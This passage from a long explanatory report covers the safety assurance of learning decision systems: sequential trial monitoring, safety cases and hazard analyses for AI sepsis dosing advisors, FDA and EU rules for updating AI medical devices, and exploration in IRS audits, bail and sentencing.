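Learning also changes the policy, so evidence about last month's version may not apply to this month's. Even if all 79 Oralytics participants had used the app at the same time, it would have made only 1,106 decisions between one Sunday update and the next, so no single version could have reached 3,000. The team could still collect evidence about a part that stays the same, such as a shield that every version's decisions have to pass through.

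A controlled trial can also miss rare harms. If severe harm affects one patient in 1,000 under usual care, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate. None of the published trials of reinforcement learning for drug dosing described here comes near that size. Preventing rare and severe harms therefore has to rely heavily on a check that blocks the known causes, and a trial can only test whether the check missed anything.

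### Checking the results as they arrive

A monitoring board can't wait until the end of a trial to find out that a policy is harming people. But an ordinary statistical test is designed for one look at the data, at a sample size fixed in advance, and each further look raises the risk of a false positive. If two policies are equally good and the board tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, the risk of at least one false positive is about 14%. With 20 looks the risk is about 25%, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain eventually.

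The same thing happens with the 3,000 cases. Suppose the team sees one violation in the first 2,995. A test planned from the start to allow one violation would need 4,742 cases, so the team continues to that number. If the true rate is one in 1,000, each test alone would wrongly declare the system safe 5% of the time, but a team that gives itself this second chance will do so about 7.6% of the time. A third chance, with two violations allowed in 6,294 cases, raises this to about 9.4%.

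Anytime-valid methods control the chance of error over all possible looks together. One way to build such a method is to keep a running score, like the winnings from a series of fair bets. Suppose the board will accept serious harm to 1% of patients and wants to know quickly if the rate is closer to 3%. The score starts at 1, and after each patient the board multiplies it by:

0.03/0.01 = 3 if the patient suffered serious harm

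0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98 if not

When the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99), which is exactly 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The board can therefore check the score after every patient and stop the trial as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole trial. In this example, the board would stop the trial if a third harm occurred within the first 17 patients, a fourth within the first 72 or a fifth within the first 127.

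The method controls false alarms but doesn't limit how many people are harmed before a true one. If the real rate is 3%, the score takes more than 220 patients on average to reach 20, and the policy will have harmed about seven of them by then. The board therefore also needs clinical grounds for stopping, such as one death that the system probably caused.

This flexibility usually requires more data. A score designed for a true rate of one in 5,000 needs 3,743 harmless cases, instead of 2,995, to support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. But the team doesn't have to start again after one violation. It can continue to about 5,750 cases and still make the claim, provided it chose the score in advance.

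Bongers, of the Dutch research institute CWI, is applying the idea to off-policy evaluation. In a 2026 article in *ERCIM News*, Bongers describes a player who studies records of a friend's games to find out whether another strategy would do better. The confidence intervals for the two strategies overlap, so the player collects more games and checks again. That second check invalidates ordinary intervals, because the amount of data depends on earlier results. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value at the same time. As data accumulated in simulations of a simple grid game, ordinary intervals missed the true value at least once in a growing share of runs, while the confidence sequence stayed within its error limit.

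A hospital could use such a sequence to compare a candidate policy with current practice as new records arrive. The version Bongers describes is only approximately valid and needs a large sample, so it offers little protection for the first few patients. Like other off-policy methods, it also can't correct for unrecorded factors. Bongers writes that the approach prepares the way for "truly safe reinforcement learning", because a team could stop collecting data under one policy once another had proved better. That would shorten patients' exposure to a worse policy, but they could still be harmed while the team gathered evidence.

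### Updating a drug policy after the trial

For drug dosing, the most defensible way for a system to keep learning while in use is probably through a series of fixed versions. The hospital collects results under version 1, trains version 2 offline, and runs version 2 silently before any doctor sees its advice. A small update that stays within doses doctors already use might then need only a short period in which doctors supervise its advice. An update that recommends new combinations of drugs would need another trial, and a regulator may require approval for either kind of update.

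Between versions, Zhao recommends monitoring which actions the system chooses, how outcomes differ between groups of patients, how often doctors override it, and whether data quality has changed. A marked change should lead to a review, a return to the earlier version or a new prospective evaluation. The hospital has to keep the earlier version working and know that it still suits its patients. If guidelines or the mix of patients have changed since version 1, going back to it may be no safer than continuing, and doctors have to be able to take over the dosing.

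## The safety case for a medical system that learns

Before doctors rely on a sepsis advisor, a hospital may have estimates from old records, tests of a shield, and results from a month of silent running and a small trial. Each covers part of the question of whether the advisor is safe, and somebody has to judge whether together they are enough. Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

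### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the advisor never recommends a vasopressor dose above the cap". The evidence might be test results for the program that checks doses. The argument would be that these results support the claim because every recommendation passes through the program and testers tried doses just above and just below the cap. If recommendations could reach the ward by another route, the same results would provide very little support for the claim.

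Suppose the advisor recommends fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours for adults with sepsis in one intensive care unit. A doctor approves each dose, and the policy changes only when the hospital installs a new version. A safety case for this use doesn't cover children, a second hospital or doses that no doctor approves. It depends on five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
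|---|---|---|
| The hazards are known | Reviews by clinicians and safety engineers, past incidents, silent running | Harm of a kind that nobody listed |
| The constraints express the clinical rules | Clinicians' verdicts on sample cases, including exceptions | A dose that passes every check but that clinicians call dangerous, or a blocked dose that the patient needed |
| The enforcement works | Proofs and tests of the shield, logs of doses ordered and given | A forbidden recommendation that reaches a doctor |
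| The remaining risk is acceptable | A controlled trial with limits on harm | Harm above those limits, or doctors who approve doses unread |
| Later changes are controlled | Tests of every update, a rehearsed return to the old version | An update that nobody tested |

The safety case fails if any of its five claims is false. A hospital that is 95% confident in each claim may be only 75% confident that all five are true, because the five 5% chances of error can add up to 25%.

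The last column matters because people who build a system tend to look for evidence in its favour. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert, found that it detected 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. The model predicts sepsis and doesn't choose treatment, but a hospital whose safety case claimed that the model would find most cases would have had to withdraw that claim.

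### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

The AI Clinician, the sepsis system whose evaluation drew much criticism, has since been through part of this process. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied a method called AMLAS to it, which links each danger to patients with a requirement that the learned component must meet. Three of the researchers had helped build the AI Clinician, so this was not an independent review.

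Experts disagree about the right doses in sepsis, so the team defined doses that were clearly too low or too high. Pressures in the table are in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, gives a rough idea of whether a patient has enough fluid.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | Times the condition arose | Times clinicians gave that treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
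| A | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Mean blood pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| D | Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

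Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, or 2.2%. (The last column adds up to exactly 1,000 more, so either some decisions count under two hazards or one of the figures is wrong.) The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 hazardous decisions. It did better than clinicians on hazards A, B and D, and the difference on C was not statistically significant. Because doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, the team repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds and found the same pattern.

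The statistical test treated every decision as independent. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the AI Clinician's training data included 17,083 patients. If the assurance study used the same patients, each contributed about 58 decisions, so the differences are less certain than the test implies.

Four hazards are also too few to support the first claim. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and name further dangers, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. The list omits sudden jumps in vasopressor dose, although two of the researchers, Jia and Habli, had studied that danger in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* adds that some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so a system may recommend more fluid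 for a patient who visibly has too much. A constraint that uses the same record won't catch this hazard.

### When doctors break the rule half the time

Clinicians gave the hazardous treatment in more than half of the cases where hazard A could arise. Either they neglected most patients with dangerously low blood pressure, or the definition of the hazard leaves out something they knew.

Festor and colleagues trained models to find out which patients received hazardous treatment. For hazards A and C, these were more often patients with less organ failure, so doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some were probably dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, although the team tried to exclude them. Hazard B also has legitimate exceptions, since doctors deliberately keep blood pressure abnormally high after some brain haemorrhages.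 Hazard D looks more like a mistake that many doctors make. It was associated with low urine output, which doctors commonly treat with large volumes of fluid, and this may do harm without helping the kidneys.

These definitions work reasonably well for comparing doctors with an algorithm, but they aren't ready to be hard constraints. A hospital could ask clinicians to read 200 of the 15,630 decisions under hazard A. If the clinicians judged 60 justified, the constraint would be wrong about three times in ten and would need exceptions. The system could apply those exceptions only if the record contained the relevant facts.

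The threshold is another difficulty. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, give the traditional target as a mean blood pressure above 65, but report growing doubt that any single target suits every patient. Festor and colleagues chose 55, which limited hazard A to the clearest cases, so an untreated patient at 58 would count as safe.

### What retraining changed

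The original AI Clinician received a reward when a patient survived to 90 days. Festor and colleagues retrained it with an extra penalty for every hazardous decision in the records. They found by trial and error that the penalty had to be 30 points to change the policy.

The retrained system recommended 18,929 hazardous treatments, 12% fewer than clinicians gave but only about 6% fewer than the original AI Clinician recommended. At this rate, a ward with 20 such patients and a decision every four hours would receive about two hazardous recommendations a day.

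One likely reason is that the AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the same treatment to everyone in a group. If a group contains ten patients with a pressure of 54 and ninety with a pressure of 60, no penalty can make the policy treat the ten differently, but a shield could, because it would read each patient's blood pressure. Retraining therefore doesn't support the claim that the enforcement works. It may still be worthwhile because a policy that proposes fewer forbidden doses gives the shield less to correct.

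The study's evidence on benefit is weaker. The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, while the clinicians' policy scored 0. Festor and colleagues attribute the fall to the harsher reward and conclude that safety improved without substantially impairing performance. But if survival counts as 100 and death as −100, as in the original AI Clinician, a score of 99.5 means that almost no patients die and a score of 0 means that half do, and neither is believable for these patients. The team also did not test whether patients did worse after the treatments it had labelled hazardous.

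### Checking a policy against a model

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* takes a different approach. COOL-MC is a tool that combines a trained policy with a mathematical model of patients and calculates the probability of specified events exactly, instead of estimating it from simulated runs. For survival under a policy π, it solves this equation for every state s:

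x(s) = sum over s′ of P(s, π(s), s′) × x(s′), with x = 1 for survival and x = 0 for death

In the paper's small example, Treatment 0 cures 30% of patients at once and leaves the other 70% in an intermediate state, which 80% survive. Overall survival is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80, or 86%. Treatment 1 kills 60% and leaves 40% in the same intermediate state, so survival is 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%. Every policy in this model has a survival rate between 32% and 86%.

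The real test used ICU-Sepsis, the benchmark on which Zhang and Mi tested their guideline filter. It groups records from about 17,000 patients into 716 patient conditions, each an average of similar records described by 47 measurements, and has 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. In the results below, "severe organ failure" and "high lactate" mean values in the top quarter, and "low blood pressure" means values in the bottom quarter.

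| Event | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest probability under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| Survival without ever having severe organ failure | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| Severe organ failure together with high lactate | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| Severe organ failure at some point | 44.3% | Not reported |
| Low blood pressure at some point | 52.7% | Not reported |

These limits help in judging other results. Zhang and Mi's constrained policy, with 78.4% survival before they added the filter, was about nine points short of the best possible, 87.5%. On a scale from −100 to 100, that maximum scores about 75, so the AI Clinician's 99.5 is higher than any policy could achieve in a model built from the same database. The limits also show which constraints no policy can satisfy. A rule that patients must never have low blood pressure would fail for more than half of them under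 every policy, partly because some arrive with it.

The paper then examines one policy, trained first to copy the best policy for the model and then on 25,000 simulated courses of treatment. During the second phase, a shield replaced any choice that was not among the best with one that was. The policy reached the maximum survival of 87.5%, which is unsurprising because the shield was already based on the best choices. The shield did not enforce clinical rules, so the result is not evidence that shielding by such rules preserves survival.

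In 93.4% of conditions, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours influenced the policy's choice more than any other input. A survival figure alone would not have shown this. The policy may be continuing or adjusting earlier doses without responding to how the patient is doing. That works when earlier doses reflect the patient's condition, as they usually do in the records, but if an earlier dose was a mistake, the policy could repeat it.

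The tool could also check for the four hazards from the 2022 study. The paper suggests checking how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, but doesn't report a result. This is worth checking because the policy recommends no treatment in 32.4% of conditions.

### Why the proof doesn't cover patients

The calculation is exact, but its input probabilities are estimates. Suppose 20 patients in one condition received a treatment and 16 improved. The model records a probability of 0.8, and the checker uses that figure as if it were exact, though the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.94. ICU-Sepsis has 17,900 combinations of condition and treatment (716 × 25), which is more than its number of patients, although each patient contributes several decisions. As in the earlier sepsis studies, unrecorded reasons for treatment can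 also bias the estimates.

Grouping patients can also hide hazards, because a group with an average pressure of 62 may include people at 54, and a check on the average would miss them. COOL-MC handles only policies that depend only on the present state, so it can't verify a limit on sudden dose changes unless the state includes the previous dose. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and treatment has changed since. The paper warns that its results should not guide clinical practice.

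A proof about the software is much stronger, because whether the policy ever recommends a dose above the cap depends on the policy and the shield, not on how patients respond. There are 716 possible inputs, so a program can check them all. Such a proof supports the claim that the enforcement works, but it adds little to the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on what happens to patients.

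### Who accepts the remaining risk

Even a perfect shield doesn't prevent harm from permitted doses that are wrong for the patient, from faulty records or from hazards nobody listed. Somebody has to compare this harm with the harm under usual care and decide whether it is acceptable. A small trial can't settle this, because it takes about 3,000 patients without severe harm to support a claim that the rate of severe harm is below one in 1,000.

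*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, finds that most of the evidence on AI for fluid treatment is still retrospective. It supports using AI for decision support at this stage but calls for stronger evidence before any system treats patients unsupervised. A safety case that relies on supervision has to include evidence about the supervisors. If the retrained AI Clinician ran without a shield and doctors caught 95% of its hazardous recommendations, about one would still get through every nine days in the 20-bed ward. Zhao adds that a doctor's decision to override the advice may change later training data, so the hospital should specify beforehand how it will analyse overrides.

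### Updating an approved device in the United States

Even when the first four claims hold, they hold only for the version the hospital tested. Regulators face the same problem because they traditionally approve a fixed product.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the agency authorises the planned changes together with the original application, so the manufacturer doesn't have to file a new application for each one. The FDA published final guidance in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

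A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists as the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. A plan for the sepsis advisor might look like this:

1. The manufacturer will retrain the policy once a year on new records. The drugs, the dose range and the shield stay the same.
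2. It will train each version offline, test it on separate patients and run it silently. It will install the version only if no forbidden dose appears and the rate of hazardous proposals doesn't rise.
3. It will assess which groups of patients could do worse, and explain how it would detect this and restore the old version.

Much of this would also support the fifth claim in the safety case. Adding a drug, treating children or removing the doctor's approval would fall outside the plan and probably require a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance explains when a change still needs one. The guidance covers the three main routes to the US market: premarket approval for the riskiest devices, 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale, and De Novo classification for new kinds of lower-risk device. Knobbe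 Martens, a law firm, notes that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties.

A system that updates its own policy every week would be harder to fit into such a plan, because nobody can describe next month's policy. The manufacturer could instead specify what the updates may not change and which tests each version must pass. This approach might suit an app that sends reminders but not a system that doses vasopressors.

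### The European Union's two sets of rules

In the European Union, a medical AI system has to comply with device law and, from 2028, with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* explains that the second group includes AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. A sepsis advisor would almost certainly fall into this group.

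The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties. It gives delays in preparing technical standards and national assessment bodies as reasons. The main dates are now as follows, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*:

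| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models and governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, previously due on 2 August 2026 |
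| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, including medical devices, previously due on 2 August 2027 |

Lawmakers considered moving medical devices out of the main high-risk rules, but Taylor Wessing reports that the final text kept them in. To reduce duplication, the Commission can limit duties under the Act where device law already gives equal or better protection. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, this power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027, so manufacturers may have only a year between learning their exact duties and having to meet them.

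Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning after it reaches the market, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. This is close to the American approach. The power to limit duplicate duties does not extend to Article 43. Under device law, changes that could affect a certified device's safety or performance also generally need the notified body's approval.

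In December 2025, the Commission proposed changing device law to replace fixed five-year certificates with continuing reviews based on risk. The changes would also put some software in a lower risk class and let manufacturers rely more on computer-based studies. Mondaq's 2026 chapter on medical technology describes the proposal as still before the Parliament and the Council. Continuing reviews would suit a sepsis advisor whose policy changes, but relying more on computer studies would bring back the problems of simulated patients.

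It is unclear whether any approved device already learns by reinforcement on its own patients. Such a device would be unusual, because none of the drug-dosing trials described earlier clearly updated its policy on the people it was treating, and Zhao describes most reported progress in the field as far from routine use. Settling the question would require searching the regulators' registers and then checking the manufacturers' documents, because a register entry may not explain how a product learns.

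## Legal decisions by public authorities: what would have to be shown

A hospital usually finds out what happened to the patients it treated, but a tax authority finds out whether a return was wrong only if it audits that return, and an inspector learns about illegal pollution only at the factories she visits. An authority that never looks anywhere new can't discover what it is missing, so among legal decisions, audits and inspections offer the strongest case for exploration.

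### Why methods made for advertising don't fit

*Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "advertisement fallacy" for applying the methods of online advertising to government unchanged. A company testing two advertisements on its website sees within seconds whether a visitor clicks, has few goals besides clicks, and doesn't have to justify showing one advertisement instead of the other.

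Public authorities usually have several objectives. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wants to recover unpaid tax, but it also has to estimate how much tax goes unpaid across the whole population. Audits of suspicious returns serve the first aim and reveal little about everyone else. Henderson and colleagues suggest writing the problem with limits on the error of the estimate:

maximise tax recovered

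subject to |E[estimate] − true average| / true average ≤ β, and variance of estimate ≤ κ

The first limit caps bias, which is error in a consistent direction. The second caps how much the estimate varies by luck.

Results also arrive late, and the delay can depend on the result. According to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. Suppose half of 100 audited partnerships owe more tax, and their audits take three years while the others take one. After a year, 50 audits have closed and none has found an error. A system that learned only from closed audits would predict that partnerships owe no more tax and stop selecting them for audit.

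A system that chooses where to inspect also chooses its own training data, which can create a feedback loop. Suppose one factory breaks the rules on 20% of days and another on 50%. An inspector visits each once and finds a violation only at the first, which has a 10% chance of happening. From then on, the system sends her to the factory with the higher average number of violations found per visit. The first factory's average falls but never reaches zero, while the second's stays at zero because she never goes back, even though it breaks the rules more often. Companies could also create such a loop deliberately. Henderson and colleagues describe a group of similar firms pooling money to fight every audit until the system learns that auditing them isn't worthwhile.

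The last difference is the duty to decide on rational grounds. US courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". Henderson and colleagues take this to mean that an agency may have to show that its system ignored forbidden factors, considered the required ones and reached a reasoned decision. Accurate predictions don't establish any of this. Henderson and colleagues cite a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the records only because doctors treated those patients faster.

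Deleting a forbidden factor from the data may not help if other facts reveal it. One remedy is to train the system to summarise each case in a way that predicts the right answer well but the forbidden factor badly. However, many legal limits concern an authority's reasons for choosing somebody, while most safe-learning methods limit only which actions the system may take. Henderson and colleagues also doubt that limits the system meets only on average are suitable for sensitive legal questions.

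### One hundred audits by lottery

Suppose an authority can audit 1,000 of a million taxpayers. It uses 900 audits on the returns its model finds most suspicious and picks the other 100 at random. Each taxpayer then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked at random.

If 30 of the 100 random audits find unpaid tax, the authority can estimate that 30% of taxpayers underpay, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The 900 targeted audits can't supply this estimate, because the model selected them for being unusual. The random audits can also find what the model misses. If 10,000 taxpayers use a new tax dodge that the model rates as low-risk, the random audits have a 63% chance of catching at least one of them. If only 1,000 use it, the chance is about 10%.

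A hundred audits don't give a precise estimate. US budget guidance from 2018 called for estimates of improper payments to within 3 percentage points. In this example, that would take about 900 random audits, nearly the whole audit budget. Later guidance gave agencies more freedom.

The authority can get more from its audits by giving suspicious returns a higher chance of selection and correcting for it afterwards with weights, much as off-policy evaluation does:

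estimated average = (1/N) × sum over audited returns of (tax found / chance of selection)

N is the number of taxpayers. The result is correct on average if every return has some known chance of selection, but here too a single case can change the total a lot. If a return has a one in 10,000 chance of selection and its audit finds $500, that audit adds $5 million to the estimated total for the population.

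Random selection also doesn't correct for what examiners miss, so the IRS adjusts its estimates. For sole proprietors, the adjustment raised estimated unpaid tax from $34 billion to $80 billion, according to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by GAO, the office that audits US agencies for Congress.

### Replaying nine years of audits

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested these ideas with the IRS on audits from 2006 to 2014. The IRS had chosen the returns by stratified random sampling and examined them almost line by line, so the researchers already knew the result of auditing each one. For each year, an algorithm picked 600 returns from more than 10,000. It picked at random for the first two years, and results arrived a year late, so when it chose returns for 2008, it knew only the results from 2006.

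The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The algorithm can set aside some audits for the returns with the highest predictions.
3. It converts the other predictions into scores and groups returns with similar scores. A setting controls how strongly the scores favour high predictions.
4. It picks a group at random, with better odds for groups with higher scores, then picks a return at random within the group.
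5. Once the results arrive, it estimates the population average with the correction above and retrains the model.

In the table, "bias" is the average error in the estimate of mean unpaid tax, and "spread" is the standard deviation of that error across runs. An audit "found nothing" if it found less than $200.

| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
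| Highest predictions only | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random share | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for steadier estimates | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All at random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The first four methods found similar amounts of tax, and the differences could be due to chance. Selecting about a tenth of cases at random, as in the lottery example, cut the bias by more than half and cost at most about 5% of the revenue.

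Henderson and colleagues prefer their own method because many public bodies need estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased, but an unbiased estimate can still be far off in a given year. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 31% for their method when set for revenue, and about 10% for the mixture with a random share. The advantage of an unbiased estimate appears over several years, because random errors tend to cancel out while a bias of 6% remains.

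Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax, with no deliberate exploration after the first two years. The researchers suggest that returns vary so much from year to year that the algorithm was still exposed to new kinds of case. They warn that this variation may not be enough in a larger population, and the IRS has well over 100 million returns to choose from. The study also couldn't measure deterrence, because it replayed old audits. Choosing some returns at random may discourage cheating, since nobody can be sure of escaping an audit.

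### Is the lottery fair to the people it picks?

Every taxpayer faces the same small risk of being drawn, about 0.4% over 40 years of filing, but only the 100 who are drawn each year have to undergo an audit to produce information that benefits everyone. If the study's rates applied to the example, about 53 of those 100 audits would find nothing, compared with about 37 if the authority had targeted them. The lottery would therefore burden about 17 more honest taxpayers a year.

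Those taxpayers may also face a more thorough audit than usual, even if they are under no suspicion, because IRS research audits cover nearly the whole return, whereas ordinary audits look at specific issues. The authority could compensate them for their time, and it should avoid delaying their refunds, since some low-income families rely on refunds for rent.

With those protections, the lottery seems defensible. An audit doesn't change what anyone owes. The authority can also give each person a true and lawful reason, which is that it needs to measure unpaid tax and everyone had the same chance of selection.

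The 900 targeted audits may be harder to defend, because they depend on what the designer tells the model to predict. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) studied about 71,900 random IRS audits from 2010 to 2014 and found that both the rate of underreporting and the average amount were highest among the highest earners. Yet after 2010 the IRS audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 more often than any higher tenth of earners.

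More flexible models predicted more accurately whether a return was wrong, but they moved audits from high earners to middle earners. Predicting how much tax was missing moved audits towards high earners and raised more revenue. When Black and colleagues instead maximised revenue per dollar of audit cost, nearly all the audits fell on people with lower incomes, because the IRS can audit them cheaply by post. For example, a $50 postal audit that recovers $500 returns ten times its cost, while a $10,000 field audit that recovers $50,000 returns only five times its cost but brings in a hundred times as much money. The choice of reward therefore decides who gets audited, and somebody with legal authority should make it openly.

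### What the IRS uses now

The IRS combines random and targeted selection in its research audits, and GAO reports that AI models now help choose the sample. For tax year 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 returns at random from groups, some of them formed to learn about new kinds of error. It chose another 2,500 because they were likely to produce a large tax change. The first sample is deliberate exploration, although GAO does not describe the system as reinforcement learning.

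The IRS stopped using its old sampling method after tax year 2019, before it had evaluated the new one. The sample has also shrunk from about 45,000 returns in 2001 to 4,000. It used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers and now includes fewer than 500 a year. GAO found that no set of documents was complete enough for an analyst to run or update the models.

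The models that select ordinary audits were not learning from their own results when TIGTA examined them in 2025. They looked for unusual patterns in current returns, and the IRS had no process for showing that they worked better than earlier methods. TIGTA recommended using audit results to improve the models, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. This is sensible, but the models' selections would then affect the data used to train them. The random sample would therefore matter more, but the IRS has made it smaller. Money (2026), a personal finance site, reports that the IRS opened 205,000 audits in the 2025 fiscal year. A random sample of 1,500 would be less than 1% of those, compared with 10% in the lottery example.

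| System | Status in the sources | Does it learn from its own choices? |
|---|---|---|
| IRS research sample | In use | The IRS updates the models, most recently in 2023 as of GAO's report |
| IRS model that flags individual returns | In use | Not as of May 2025 |
| IRS model that selects individual returns for audit | Pilot as of May 2025 | Not as of May 2025 |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | Tested on past audits | Yes, in the replay |

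The public can't easily check for others. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt as research.

The AI policy that the IRS (2026) issued in February requires an independent review of every "high-impact" use before an official accepts the risk. According to Money, this category includes AI that influences who gets audited. But the policy lets officials certify a pilot that skips one or more of the minimum safeguards. A learning system has the least experience during a pilot, so that exception should not extend to a system that explores.

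### Bail, sentencing and benefits

A court likewise learns whether a defendant will return for trial only by releasing him. Exploration would mean releasing some defendants the system would otherwise detain, because detaining more people at random would not provide this information.

Suppose a system recommends detaining 1,000 defendants and the court releases 100 of them at random to check its predictions. The other 900 stay in jail although nothing about their cases distinguishes them from the 100. If the court considers the releases safe enough, each of the 900 can ask why he is still in jail. If it doesn't, it is exposing the public to a danger it has already recognised. A random tax audit creates no such conflict, because being selected doesn't change what the taxpayer legally owes.

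Exploration is worse in sentencing. To learn whether two years in prison prevents more crime than one, a system would have to give similar offenders different sentences. Some would spend an extra year in prison for the sake of the data, and no later correction could give that year back. In a benefits office, exploration could mean refusing a claim that the office believes is valid, which is unlawful. Paying doubtful claims at random would be kinder, but it would treat people with equally doubtful claims differently and might require recovering money they have already spent.

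Authorities can still explore choices that don't affect anyone's rights. A court could test when to send reminders about hearings, much as Oralytics tested prompts to brush teeth. A benefits office might vary the order in which officers review files, provided nobody waits past a legal deadline. The US Social Security Administration already uses a model to find disability claims likely to succeed, so staff can review them sooner. Henderson and colleagues discuss how such a model could learn from reviewers' decisions while avoiding forbidden factors.

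### Judges and inspectors already differ

Supporters of exploration can reply that similar cases already get different treatment. One judge releases a defendant whom another would detain, and Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that two health inspectors could give the same restaurant drastically different scores. If a person's outcome already depends partly on which official handles the case, a small, recorded amount of randomness might seem no worse, and the authority would at least learn from it.

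Human decisions are an imperfect standard, but that doesn't justify adding more variation. A judge who detains a defendant has to give reasons based on the defendant's case, and a higher court can reject them. If a random draw decided the detention, an appeal court would have no reasons about the defendant to examine. Legal systems also treat unexplained differences between judges as a fault and try to reduce them through guidelines and appeals.

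Where a court assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can still learn from the existing differences by comparing the results of strict and lenient judges, without changing any decision. This is offline learning, and it covers only defendants on whom the judges would disagree.

Differences in how officials judge can also distort the data. If a system learns from restaurant inspectors' scores, it may send more inspections to the areas where the strictest inspectors work. The authority would need to rotate inspectors, or have two of them score the same restaurants, to tell whether poor scores are due to the restaurant or the inspector.

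### Rewarding decisions that survive a debate

A system that decides about people must give reasons. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) tested whether training could reward decisions that are easier to justify. They used records of 18,585 sepsis patients. One policy learned from ordinary medical rewards, and a second, which they wanted to make justifiable, also earned rewards for winning debates against the first.

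In each debate, two neural networks argue for the two policies' treatments. They take turns revealing facts about the patient, such as a laboratory value, until they have revealed six of the 44 on record. A third network, the judge, sees only those six facts and says which treatment they support better. The second policy gains 5 points if the judge prefers its treatment and loses 5 if the judge prefers the other. Its total reward is:

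reward = (1 − λ) × medical reward + λ × debate reward

λ sets how much the debate counts, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (nothing else counts). As λ rose, the judge preferred the second policy's treatments more often, and that policy's estimated medical performance fell slightly.

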